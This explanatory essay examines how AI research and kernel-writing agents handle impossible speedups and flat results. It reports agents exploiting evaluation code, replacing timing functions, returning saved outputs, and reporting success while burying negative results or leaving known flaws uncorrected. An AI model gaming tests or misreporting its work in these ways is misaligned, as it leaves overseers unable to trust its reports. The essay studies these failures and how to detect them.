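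Usually the correctness test is too narrow. If every test input is positive, a kernel that fails on negative numbers will pass. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) therefore adds hidden tests with four distributions of inputs. It also lets the PyTorch baseline use a faster, slightly less precise number format, because even an unremarkable kernel shows a large speedup over a slow baseline.

*FastKernels* (2026) compares new kernels with those production software already uses, and times them inside complete models. Speedups of 1.6 to 6.6 times for individual kernels shrank to at most 1.25 times for the whole model. Some shrinkage is normal, since speeding up a kernel that takes a tenth of a model's running time can't make the model more than 1.11 times faster. Only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly without changes.

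### The shortest possible time

The usual formula for the limit is

$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right)$$

It takes the larger of the two times, not their sum, because a GPU can calculate and move data at once.

Suppose a kernel reads 1 GiB of data, makes a simple change to each number and writes 1 GiB back, on a GPU whose memory can move 3.35 TB per second. The arithmetic is negligible, so the limit is

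$$\frac{2 \times 2^{30}\ \text{bytes}}{3.35 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes per second}} \approx 0.64\ \text{ms}$$

If the baseline takes 0.80 ms, no kernel that moves the same data can run more than 1.25 times as fast. A 100-fold speedup would mean moving that data in 0.008 ms, or 268 TB per second, which is 80 times what the memory can deliver. The agent can conclude that the measurement is wrong without reading any code.

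The agent has to use the memory bandwidth of its own GPU. Lin and colleagues give 8 TB per second for NVIDIA's B200, which could do the same job in 0.27 ms. An agent that assumed 3.35 TB per second on that chip would reject a valid time of 0.30 ms.

The agent also has to count only the data that a correct program must move. A baseline might write an intermediate result to memory and read it back in the next step, and a kernel that combines the two steps avoids both the write and the read. Hari and colleagues account for this by assuming that a perfect kernel reads each input once and writes each output once. Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 also halves the data moved. A small array can stay in the GPU's cache, its fast on-chip memory, between timed runs, so Lin and colleagues clear the cache before each run.

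For some kernels, arithmetic sets the minimum runtime. One of Lin and colleagues' examples moves about 126 MB, which takes only 0.016 ms on a B200, but it does 427 operations per byte, so the minimum is 0.06 ms.

Their software calculates the limit from the arrays' sizes, not their contents, so a kernel that exploits repeated values could legitimately beat that limit. They therefore treat a time below the limit as a reason to audit both the kernel and the calculation.

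### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs. Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim of speedups "as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange described the accompanying archive as "a verified CUDA kernel dataset".

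Outside engineers tested the kernels and could not confirm the speedups. By 24 February, Sakana had conceded the problem in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases, and it could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. In a longer copy of the statement in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), Sakana credits a reader, @main_horse, apologises for the oversight and promises a revised paper. Sakana's follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), reports kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

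A simple rerun would probably have exposed the memory exploit. Sakana could have filled the output memory with junk values, rerun each of the fastest kernels in a fresh process with new inputs, and compared the results with PyTorch's. A kernel that never did the calculation would have left the junk in place or returned the wrong numbers.

Comparing the speedups with the hardware limit would have raised suspicion earlier. Hari and colleagues calculated that on 59 KernelBench problems, even perfect kernels would be only 7.46 times as fast as PyTorch on average. This makes claims of 100-fold speedups suspicious, but it doesn't disprove any single one, because some problems allow more than the average and the calculation used a newer version of PyTorch than Sakana did. They also had a language model review Sakana's archive by reading the kernels without running them. It accepted a kernel for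 52 of the 59 problems, and the accepted kernels were on average 1.13 times as fast as PyTorch.

The system kept whatever scored as fastest, and people at the company then published the results without catching the fault.

### Kernel-writing agents in 2026

Some benchmarks now score kernels against the limits of the hardware. Lin and colleagues list two, *SOL-ExecBench* and CUDABench, among the seven they compare. The other five measure correctness or speedup over existing software. In *SOL-ExecBench*, a kernel that matches a well-optimised baseline scores 0.5 and one that reaches the hardware limit scores 1.

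Invalid speedups are still common. Lin and colleagues ran an agent system on all 235 of their problems and rejected 589 of its submissions, or 14.5%. These were the most frequent reasons:

| Fault | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating at a lower precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Running work in streams the timer missed | 100 | 2.5% |
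| Returning saved outputs | 67 | 1.6% |

The 14.5% covers more than impossible speedups. It includes kernels that calculate at lower precision, which really are faster but do not do the task as set. It also includes cases where an agent replaces the timing functions, which is gaming the test rather than missing an error.

Hari and colleagues tested directly for impossible speedups. They gave GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 up to 40 attempts at each of the 59 problems and flagged any kernel that ran more than 10% faster than the hardware limit. They flagged few kernels, because most false speedups were within what the GPU could deliver. Suppose PyTorch takes 10 ms, a correct kernel takes 5 ms and the hardware limit is 1 ms. A kernel that skips half the work might take 2.5 ms. It would appear to be four times as fast as PyTorch but would still be much slower than the limit.

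To catch such cases, the team had a language model compare each kernel's code with a description of the work the kernel should do. In one set-up, GPT-5.2's average speedup was 2.85x with all the checks and would have been 5.34x without them. An agent that questioned only impossible speedups would have missed most of this inflation.

In these studies, the warnings came from test software, reviewing models and people rather than from the agents that wrote the kernels. Once an agent had found a shortcut, its later attempts tended to keep it. Explicit instructions against gaming didn't reliably reduce it in GPT-5-mini, whose gamed attempts fell from 35 to 19 in one set-up but rose from 50 to 95 in another.

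Luo, Li and colleagues dealt with the saved outputs by adding rules to every agent's instructions. Agents in the project built on a false speedup of 1,000 times, but they also sometimes removed a change that helped, because an unrelated bug had caused a failure at the same time.

None of this shows how often agents question absurd speedups, because the counts leave out any agent that saw one, found the timing error and fixed it before submitting. Claude Sonnet 5 did something like this in the heart-ultrasound project, where it twice remeasured a training time it distrusted.

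### Large speedups that may be real

A huge speedup can be real. On another task, Luo, Li and colleagues accepted a kernel that was 1,101 times as fast as the PyTorch version, a bigger gain than some of the false ones. The kernel picks out the 2,048 most relevant tokens (pieces of text) for a model to use. If the text has no more than 2,048 tokens, the kernel has to pick them all, so it skips the scoring that PyTorch still does. On longer texts, where it can't always skip the scoring, it was 107 to 756 times as fast.

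The PyTorch baseline was also slow. An existing kernel from the FlashInfer library was already 52 times as fast as PyTorch, so the new kernel was about 21 times as fast as the FlashInfer one. That is still a large speedup, and nobody on the team reviewed the code by hand, so the result depends on the benchmark's checks. But the speedup has a specific explanation, which anyone can test by timing short and long texts separately.

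Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports another very large speedup, on a test the company gives each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and is asked to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

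A 52-fold speedup may be possible even though a person achieves only a 4-fold speedup in a working day, because the human figure isn't a hardware limit. Whether it is possible depends more on the starting code. If the faster version does the same work, the original must have taken at least 52 times the shortest possible time, so it was using less than 2% of what the hardware could do. That can happen, for example, when a program feeds a GPU one small example at a time and leaves it idle in between. If the original was already using 20%, the largest possible speedup would be 5-fold, and a 52-fold result would have to be an error. Anthropic itself warns that the figure depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it isn't a real-world training speedup.

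The next check is whether both versions do the same training. They should process the same number of examples and reach about the same held-out loss across several seeds. Timing the whole program would rule out most of the timer faults described above. Undoing the changes one at a time would help show whether each accounts for its share of the speedup. Speedups multiply, so three changes that make training 4, 4 and 3.25 times faster would together make it 52 times faster.

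If the 52x speedup is an average, the individual runs matter too, because nine runs at 2x and one faulty run at 502x would also average 52x.

Anthropic emphasizes the rise from 3 to 52 more than the 52 itself, because every model takes the same test. This is reasonable, since a slow baseline would inflate both figures. But stronger models may also be better at finding loopholes. Hari and colleagues found that hard-coded outputs were common with GPT-5.2 and rare with the two weaker models. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that its models exploited loopholes in this test, but reading the code behind the fastest runs would show whether they did.

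## Do agents question flat or very poor results?

A disappointing result is harder to interpret than an impossible speedup, because most new ideas fail. Suppose an agent adds a new term to a model's loss and accuracy stays at 71%. The idea may be wrong, in which case the agent should move on. But the new term may never have reached the training code, or the test may have been too small to show a gain. In either case, the result gives the agent no good reason to drop the idea.

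An error is also less likely to be discovered when it produces a flat result. Outside engineers tested Sakana's kernels because the claimed speedups were exciting, but few people would repeat an experiment that showed no gain.

### Changes that never took effect

The clearest sign that a change had no effect is that the results with and without it match to the last digit. Training involves so many calculations that even a slight change to the loss should alter the later decimals. If the loss after 10,000 steps is 1.284730 both with and without a new loss term, the term probably had no effect on training. For example, someone may have misspelled the name of a setting, so the program used the default.

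Matching accuracies are weaker evidence. Accuracy on 200 items can take only 201 values, and two unrelated models that each get about half the items right will tie around 4% of the time. Models that agree on most items will tie more often. Comparing the losses or the individual predictions is better.

The agent should also run the unchanged version twice with the same seed. Some GPU operations add numbers in a varying order, so the same program can give slightly different results each time. If the two runs differ, a small difference between the changed and unchanged versions doesn't prove that the change took effect.

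Another quick test is to make the change far too strong. Multiplying the new loss term by 1,000 should disrupt training. If the predictions stay the same, the term isn't affecting the model. The agent has to compare the predictions, not the total loss, because the total will rise even if the term doesn't affect the model's weights.

### Tests that are too small or too easy

With 200 test items, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is

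$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 percentage points. A 2-point gain is only four items. If the agent tests each version on its own 200 items, the standard error of the difference is 5 points, and the experiment has about a 7% chance of detecting a real 2-point gain at the usual 5% threshold.

Testing both versions on the same items reduces noise, because the items on which they agree no longer add any. If the versions disagree on 10% of items, the standard error of the difference falls to about 2.2 points, still larger than the gain. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain, the agent would need about 2,000 shared items, or 9,800 per version if each were tested on a separate set. Differences between seeds add further noise.

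A flat result on so few items therefore doesn't rule out a sizable gain or loss. With separate sets of 200 items, the 95% interval around a difference of zero runs from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 10.

More items won't help if the task is so easy that both versions are nearly perfect, because neither has room to do better. If both versions perform at chance, the task may be too hard to separate them.

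### Positive controls

A positive control, which tests a case with a known effect, shows whether the experiment could have detected an effect at all.

Suppose an agent cleans a file of training messages, and a classifier that sorts messages into two equally common classes scores 78% on 200 test messages whether it trains on the original file or the cleaned one. As a first control, the agent replaces the cleaned file with a copy that has random labels. The score should fall to about 50%. If it stays at 78%, the program is probably still reading the original file.

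If the score falls, the file is reaching the training code. But a 28-point drop is easy to see on 200 messages, so this control doesn't show that the experiment could detect a 2-point gain. To check that, the agent needs a known effect of about 2 points. Suppose a much larger test has shown that training on half the data lowers this classifier's score by 2 points. The agent can repeat that comparison on several samples of 200 messages. If the measured effect ranges from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 2, the test is too small. If a larger test passes both controls, a flat result on it would be good evidence that cleaning doesn't help this classifier much.

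A published method can also serve as a positive control. If the agent's copy of the method scores far below the published figure, the agent should find out why before comparing anything with that copy.

| Explanation | Sign | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The change never took effect | Losses or predictions match to the last digit | Make the change absurdly strong |
| The test is too small | The interval includes gains that would matter | Add test items and seeds |
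| The task is too easy or too hard | Both versions are near perfect or near chance | Change the difficulty |
| The set-up is broken | The baseline is far below its published score | Reproduce the baseline first |
| The idea is wrong | The controls pass and the interval is narrow and close to zero | Report the negative result |

### Four attempts at an autonomous paper

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper with little human help, three of which failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro agents planned and evaluated the work, while Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, wrote and ran the experiments. These models all date from 2025, so newer agents may do better.

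One failed attempt involved Dreamer, a system that learns a model of its environment from images and uses it to choose actions. Dreamer learns partly by reconstructing images pixel by pixel. The agents were testing whether it would do better with a loss based on how a vision model represents each image. Claude Code rewrote Dreamer and introduced several faults. The program supplied zeros instead of real rewards, so the part of Dreamer that predicts rewards had nothing to learn from. Another command cut the link between the new loss and the network that reconstructs the images, so the loss could not train that network.

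The baseline performed 95% below established benchmarks, but the agents tested the hypothesis anyway. A separate evaluation agent later concluded that the comparison was invalid and that the whole implementation needed redoing. The project's records also show that an agent eventually traced the lack of learning to the zero rewards. If the agents had first tried to reproduce the published score, they would have known about the problem before they compared anything.

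In another failed attempt, the agents compared two planning methods on FrozenLake, a simple game in which the player crosses ice without falling into holes. Both methods had a catastrophe rate of 0.0, so the new method had no room to improve on the old one. Trehan and Chopra write in their main text that the models missed this weakness even on reflection, but their appendix quotes an evaluation agent that pointed it out. The models may have missed it while planning and noticed it after seeing the results. A reckless planner would have been a good positive control, because if even it never fell in, the game was too easy.

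Trehan and Chopra use the term "overexcitement" for the models' tendency to report success despite clear failures and to exaggerate the importance of their work. The models picked out positive headline figures from results with fundamental problems. Trehan and Chopra attribute this to the models' reliance on reports from the experiment stage instead of the raw logs.

The successful attempt shows that agents can also learn from a poor result. The project aimed to detect jailbreaks, prompts that trick a language model into giving harmful answers. The proposed detector collects several answers to the same prompt and measures how much their meanings differ, on the theory that a jailbreak makes the model refuse in some answers and comply in others. It missed 85–98% of the harmful prompts. The agent in charge of revisions then changed the project's goal to explaining why the method had failed.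 According to further experiments, most of the misses came from consistent refusals. A well-trained model often refuses in nearly the same words each time, and the detector classifies prompts with consistent answers as harmless.

Simpler detectors did better on the same prompts, which makes a fault in the test data a less likely explanation, much as a positive control would. The resulting paper got into Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. But people had to deal with degenerate outputs and statistical problems, and the agents' first draft played down the limitations. Four projects are also too few to show how often agents handle poor results well.

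### Six days on an unpublished question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger model on questions from two papers that were not yet public. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to GPUs. Researchers who had worked on the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

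The agents often abandoned ambitious ideas after small tests. One agent was asked to develop an alarm that would warn users when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. It considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no such alarm could exist and wrote a paper about the negative result.

Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. But he also wrote that, in his experience, the signals the agent had tried don't work. So the individual negative results may have been right, even though a few failures couldn't support such a general conclusion. The agent raised much the same objection in its final self-review, so it had the criticism before it finished.

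The other question was whether changes to a language model's weights could control its personality. The agent found that training a model on the style of harmful answers didn't make it behave harmfully in general. Kirgis and colleagues call this result potentially interesting, but David Africa, one of the original researchers, suspected it was largely due to the small, handmade training sets, since such behaviour is hard to produce anyway. As a positive control, the agent could have trained the same model in the same way on data that had produced harmful behaviour in earlier studies. If the behaviour still didn't appear, the negative result for style would mean very little.

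Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent, so they could have run larger tests. Their self-reviews never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which make a weak experiment easier to judge but no more informative. *Into the Unknown* describes an agent that similarly wrote its paper around results it knew fell short, when it could have gone back to the method.

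Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. By contrast, in the 800 projects that Fei and colleagues studied, the judge found agents reporting success while burying negative results in 78.1% of cases. Some of the difference may be because Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to produce a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results.

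The team repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to see whether the model and scaffold explained the failure. This agent also honestly reported a negative finding after tests that were too small. Unlike Opus 4.8, it ran short of money because it spent most of its budget on different hypotheses before trying to scale one up. But it improved on the earlier run by finding a real dataset with the kind of change the alarm was meant to detect.

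The evidence covers only two research questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. But readers who doubt the overall grades can still see the underpowered tests in the agents' work.

### Do agents debug bad results more readily than good ones?

People tend to check unexpected results more carefully than expected ones. *Fooling Ourselves* (Nuzzo, 2015) describes a study that followed three molecular biology laboratories through 165 experiments. In 88% of the cases where results contradicted expectations, the scientists blamed the way they had done the experiment. They gave expected results little or no scrutiny. The statistician Andrew Gelman told Nuzzo that he had missed a sign error in one of his papers because the results seemed reasonable.

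The laboratory study can't show that scientists overlook more errors in expected results, because the unexpected results may really have contained more errors. Ferman and Finamor (2025) dealt with this problem in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* by giving everyone the same error. Applicants for research jobs at the World Bank analysed data from an invented trial of a teaching programme. The accompanying notes explained that 99 marked a missing test score. Applicants who treated 99 as a real score would find a clear effect, although the true effect was about zero.

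The applicants had first read about six studies in which similar programmes helped pupils. For a random half of them, the error made the new programme look harmful, and for the other half it made the programme look helpful. A second question then reversed the direction of the error.

Only 7.8% of those who first saw the expected result caught the error at that point. Ferman and Finamor estimate that an unexpected result raised detection by 1.4 percentage points, or about 18%. The evidence for this difference is weak, because the p-value is about 0.05 and the estimate relies on answers to the second question, which they had not planned to use. On the first question alone, the difference was 1.0 percentage point, with a p-value of 0.61. It is much clearer that over 90% of applicants missed the error even when the result contradicted all six studies.

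In the alarm project, the agent questioned an unexpectedly good result. A repeat of the experiment on a second model briefly seemed to overturn its negative finding. A positive result would have made a better paper, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. By then it had reason to expect failure, so surprise may have prompted the check. It had accepted the earlier negative results much more quickly.

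An agent could also debug bad results more often without preferring good ones, because it works until it reaches a target. Suppose 100 runs each contain a bug that puts the score below the target, another 100 each contain a bug that puts it above, and each round of debugging fixes half the remaining bugs. If the agent debugs only while the score is below the target, about 12 of the first 100 bugs will remain after three rounds, along with all 100 of the others.

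A loop like autoresearch reverts edits that lower the score, so it may discard a good idea with buggy code instead of debugging it.

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether research agents treat good and bad results differently, but an experiment could do so by adapting Ferman and Finamor's design. Experimenters could give an agent a fixed classifier and 1,000 test items, 500 of them unlabelled. The data file stores each missing label as 0, which is also the code for one of the two classes, and the notes explain this. The classifier gets 350 of the 500 labelled items right, so its true accuracy is 70%.

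The bug treats missing labels as real zeros. In one version, the classifier predicts 0 for all 500 unlabelled items, which raises the score to 85% (850 out of 1,000). In the other, it predicts 0 for only 200 of them, which lowers the score to 55%. The bug and the notes are the same in both versions, and both scores are wrong by 15 points. The experimenters would count how often agents find the bug before reporting a score. They would also need versions without missing labels to measure false alarms.

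Varying what agents expect would help show whether they react to bad results or to surprising ones. Half the agents could read that similar classifiers score about 85%, and the other half that they score about 55%. If agents investigate the lower score more often regardless of what they read, they are reacting to bad results. If they mostly investigate whichever score differs from what they read, they are reacting to surprise.

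If agents caught the bug in 30% of runs with the high score and 50% with the low one, about 90 runs of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference as small as the one Ferman and Finamor estimated would take about 6,200 runs of each. That would be hard to arrange with job applicants, but it may be feasible with agents if the task is short.

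## Why do doubtful results reach the final report?

An agent may report a false result because it doesn't know enough to see that the number is impossible, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't habitually check. It may also notice the problem but forget it during a long task, or recognize the fault and report the result anyway. Training could explain why agents fail to check results or report ones they know are bad, if developers rewarded the model for high scores but not for finding its own mistakes.

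An experimenter could tell most of these explanations apart by showing the agent its own result and asking whether it is believable.

| Explanation | Asked in a fresh session | Asked at the end of the project | Not asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the knowledge | Misses the fault | Misses the fault | Never mentions it |
| Doesn't check by habit | Finds it | Finds it | Never mentions it |
| Loses sight of it | Finds it | Misses it | Mentions it early, then drops it |
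| Sees it and reports anyway | Finds it | Finds it | Mentions it but keeps the conclusion |

Nobody seems to have run this full comparison, but several studies cover parts of it.

### Agents that see the fault and report the result anyway

The main evidence for this explanation is the study by Fei and colleagues, in which 82.5% of projects ended with a known serious flaw and an unrevised conclusion. In the project on forecasting heating and cooling loads, the agent tested whether a simple, interpretable model could match a neural network. Much of its work was careful. It downloaded real energy data, split them by date and kept the test period out of the data preparation. It then reported that the simple model had 22.4% less error than the neural network.

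The neural network had learned almost nothing. Its R², the share of the variation in the loads that its forecasts explained, was 0.076. Always forecasting the average would score about 0, and the agent noted that such networks usually exceed 0.6. When required to write a peer review of its own report, the agent called the baseline "almost certainly broken" and the headline finding "uninterpretable".

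The agent could have retrained the network or, with one line of code, compared its model with a forecast that repeats the last observed load. It did neither, and left the 22.4% at the start of the abstract. The winning model may also have been weak. If the 22.4% refers to root-mean-square error, the model's R² was about 1 − 0.924 × 0.776², or 0.44, which is also well short of 0.6.

In another project, Claude Opus 4.8 calculated how strongly a chemical system favours one of two mirror-image forms of a molecule. It found a difference of about 2.0 kcal/mol, compared with exactly 0.0 for a control. An exact zero is suspicious in a simulation, and the agent found that its program had generated identical sets of structures for the two forms, so the control could not have given any other answer. It also noted that its energies varied by about 9 kcal/mol and that one seed had reversed the sign of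 the effect. The agent still called the 2.0 kcal/mol difference "robust" in its conclusion and contrasted it with the control's zero, and an automated grader gave the project full marks.

In 60.8% of the projects, the agent acknowledged contrary evidence but ignored it in its conclusion. For example, GLM-5.2 used a dataset it had made to test whether a model benefits from combining text with other data. According to its review, the formula behind the dataset limited how much the text could contribute, so perhaps no model could have benefited. The agent still concluded that it had refuted the idea.

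Critical flaws got past the agent's final review in 62.8% of the projects. The agent missed these flaws, so the figure is evidence of a different failure. MiniMax M3 calculated that a study had a 23% chance of detecting the effect it was looking for, but its formula counted a factor of six twice. The usual formula gives 8–14%. When reviewing the paper, the agent praised this calculation as its strongest contribution.

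In at least 362 of the 800 projects (45%), the agent must have left a known flaw uncorrected and also missed another one, since 660 + 502 − 800 = 362.

| Model (100 projects each) | Reviewed its work superficially | Missed a critical flaw | Left a known flaw uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 | 49 | 84 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36 | 50 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 60 | 82 |
| MiniMax M3 | 40 | 61 | 84 |
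| GPT-5 mini | 60 | 65 | 87 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 54 | 67 | 60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37 | 73 | 87 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 41 | 77 | 92 |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the least likely to review its work superficially or miss a critical flaw, but it left known flaws uncorrected about as often as most of the other models. It may still have corrected more flaws, because an agent that finds ten serious flaws and fixes nine is still counted as leaving known flaws uncorrected. Gemini 3.5 Flash left known flaws uncorrected least often, but perhaps because it wrote fewer of them down. It omitted critical limitations from 79 of its 100 reports, the most of any model.

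### How the study may have raised the figure

The agents' instructions may account for part of the 82.5%. They required the agent to add a peer review naming the weakest point in its argument and the evidence that would change the verdict, but they did not require it to fix the weakness. An agent that followed them exactly would always name a flaw and might well leave it unfixed. The instructions also required an honestly hedged conclusion when the evidence was weak, however, so the unhedged headlines are harder to excuse than the unfixed flaws.

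The judge normally had to report at least three faults from the review stage of each project, which may also have raised the figure. It also had to count a flaw as a failure if the agent named the flaw but didn't correct it.

Fei and colleagues acknowledge that time or budget pressure could explain some failures, but they don't report how much of the four hours each agent had left. This explanation is less convincing when the fix takes one line.

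The individual cases are better evidence than the percentage. In those cases, the agent's own files contain both the diagnosis and the unrevised claim, so lack of knowledge can't explain why the claim wasn't revised.

### Can models recognise these faults when asked?

Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, gave six models a paper published in 2021 on recognising rescue gestures in drone video. The paper's neural network sorted ten gestures with about 99% accuracy, but the data came from only six people. The researchers put 90% of the data in the training set and 10% in the test set, apparently by assigning individual video frames at random. If a person appears in 100 frames, the chance that none land in the test set is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. So the training and test sets would almost certainly have contained the same six people.

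GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Kimi 2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5 each received the paper with the same prompt and no earlier criticism of it. All six models called the evaluation flawed and attributed the flaw to the split between training and test data. They pointed out that test accuracy closely followed training accuracy throughout, and that the network almost never confused one gesture with another.

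This suggests that current models can recognize leakage, but the test used only one paper. Varga also made the task easier by telling the models in the prompt to examine the evaluation, the learning curves and the table of confused gestures, and to decide whether the results were free from leakage. The test didn't include a sound paper for comparison, so a model that called every paper flawed would have done just as well. In the *DISCERN* tests, agents failed to accept about 70% of clean datasets. If each of the six models independently rejected sound papers at that rate, all six would reject a given sound paper about 12% of the time (0.7⁶), and more often if they tended to make the same mistakes.

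The models named a specific and likely cause. Agents in the altered-dataset study by Gyevnár and colleagues likewise found far more of the manipulated data when their instructions included an audit. So agents often seem to know about common faults but not to use that knowledge until someone asks. Neither study shows whether an agent would be as critical of a score it had just produced.

### Evidence that agents gather and ignore

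In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (April 2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues looked more generally at how agents treat evidence. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as simulating a material or training a model to predict its energy. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying unknown ions in a solution or working out a hidden circuit from resistance measurements. Planning how to synthesise a molecule fell between the two.

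The team then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step in a sample of the trajectories as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment to an answer. It also marked the links between steps, such as evidence that contradicted a hypothesis. On 25 trajectories, its labels agreed with human labels 95.7% of the time. The resulting maps of the agent's reasoning show, for example, whether the agent gathered a result and went on without using it.

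| What the agent did | Share of labelled trajectories |
|---|---|
| Never updated a belief | 71% |
| Ignored evidence it had gathered | 68% |
| Made a claim without testing it | 53% |
| Revised a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| Tested one hypothesis with several independent lines of evidence | 7% |

The 26% is a share of all labelled trajectories, and an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. The figure therefore doesn't show how often agents changed their minds when evidence refuted their hypotheses. Measuring that would require counting only the trajectories that contained a refutation.

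Much of the unused evidence may have been harmless, so the 68% doesn't measure ignored warnings either. Agents ignored evidence in 82% of trajectories on tasks with a known procedure, where they performed best, and in 60% on tasks that required hypotheses. One would expect the opposite pattern if agents ignored evidence mainly because they lacked knowledge. But procedural tasks also produce many routine results, such as a message that a file has the right format, which an agent can often pass over without comment.

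Knowledge did matter in some domains. The team tested each model on the facts each domain requires, and two of the three effectively lacked the knowledge needed to plan syntheses or to work out a molecule's structure from its spectra. An agent without this knowledge can't be expected to notice that a spectrum rules out its answer. The models differed least in their knowledge of machine learning, the field most research agents work in.

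Agents were also worse at checking results than at producing them. When Ríos-García and colleagues divided tasks into smaller steps, agents succeeded most often at retrieving information, less often at execution, less often still at reasoning, and least often at validation. Some agents may therefore do little checking partly because they are bad at it.

### What the split between model and scaffold means

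Ríos-García and colleagues attribute 41.4% of the explained variance to the model and 1.5% to the scaffold. They got these figures in two steps. First, they estimated each model's ability from its answers to the test questions, using the formula

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ converts the result into a probability. They did this separately for knowledge and reasoning in each domain. They then used both abilities to predict success on the research tasks, together with the domain, the breadth of the task, the scaffold and the length of the tool descriptions.

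Of the variance that these factors explained, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% and the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%. Knowledge accounted for at most 27%, which is what is left after also subtracting the shares for the scaffold and the tool descriptions. This is some evidence that agents failed more from poor reasoning than from missing facts, but three models are few for separating the effects of two abilities that probably improve together.

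The gap between 41.4% and 1.5% also makes the difference in effect look larger than it is. Variance depends on squared differences, so a ratio of about 28 to 1 means the typical effect of reasoning ability was about five times that of the scaffold.

The split also depends on which models and scaffolds the team chose. Suppose two models differ by 50 points in success rate and two scaffolds differ by 10. The variance from each pair is a quarter of the squared difference, or 625 for the models and 25 for the scaffolds. The scaffolds then account for about 4% of the total. If the models differed by only 10 points, the same scaffolds would account for half.

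The two scaffolds in the study were very similar. In ReAct, the agent writes its reasoning and tool calls in a single stream of text, while in the other scaffold it makes tool calls in a structured format. Neither had a separate reviewer or required the agent to resolve contradictions before reporting. The small share attributed to the scaffold therefore shows that the format of the tool calls hardly mattered, but it doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that scaffold engineering alone cannot fix how agents reason.

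The split also describes task success, not whether the agent ignored evidence. The 68% and the 26% can't be used to compare scaffolds because all the labelled trajectories came from ReAct. A large share for the model doesn't show what is wrong with it either, because training determines a model's knowledge, reasoning and habits.

In a further experiment, agents received part of a successful earlier run, including its reasoning and tool calls. On procedural tasks, one or two steps were enough to raise the success rate. In chemical analysis, structure elucidation and synthesis planning, the rate rose only when agents received all but the last step or two. Agents that only needed a reminder of how to proceed would probably have improved with fewer steps, so the result suggests a lack of ability in those domains.

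### Explanations that the agent's own data contradict

An agent can also get a correct-looking result and explain it with a claim that its own data refute. In *Position*, a workshop paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Eulig (2026) found this in 7 of 28 short research projects. The agents had a simulator that sends particles past a light sensor in ice, and they had to find out whether the light's arrival times can distinguish muons from electrons.

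One good measure is the share of photons (particles of light) that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first. This share is higher for muons than for electrons because muons produce a sharp early burst. Three of the five agents that received no hints instead calculated the share of photons in the first 20–25% of each event's own time range. At 10 metres, this share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, so the agents concluded that electrons produce the sharper burst.

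The difference came from the number of photons. The typical electron event had 114 photons and the typical muon event had 14, so electron events were more likely to include a late photon that stretched the range. Suppose 99 photons arrive within 10 nanoseconds and one more arrives at 80 nanoseconds. The first quarter of the range then lasts 20 nanoseconds and contains 99% of the photons, however gradually they began to arrive. When Eulig applied the fixed one-nanosecond window to the same events, muons scored 0.37 and electrons 0.17. The agents' measure gave a tie at 25 metres, where the two particles produced similar numbers of photons.

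These three agents may have lacked the insight to see the problem. Five others received the right formula and an explanation of the physics. All five used the formula correctly and noticed that it became unreliable at 25 metres. That test was fairly easy, because the instructions already contained the hardest part of the solution.

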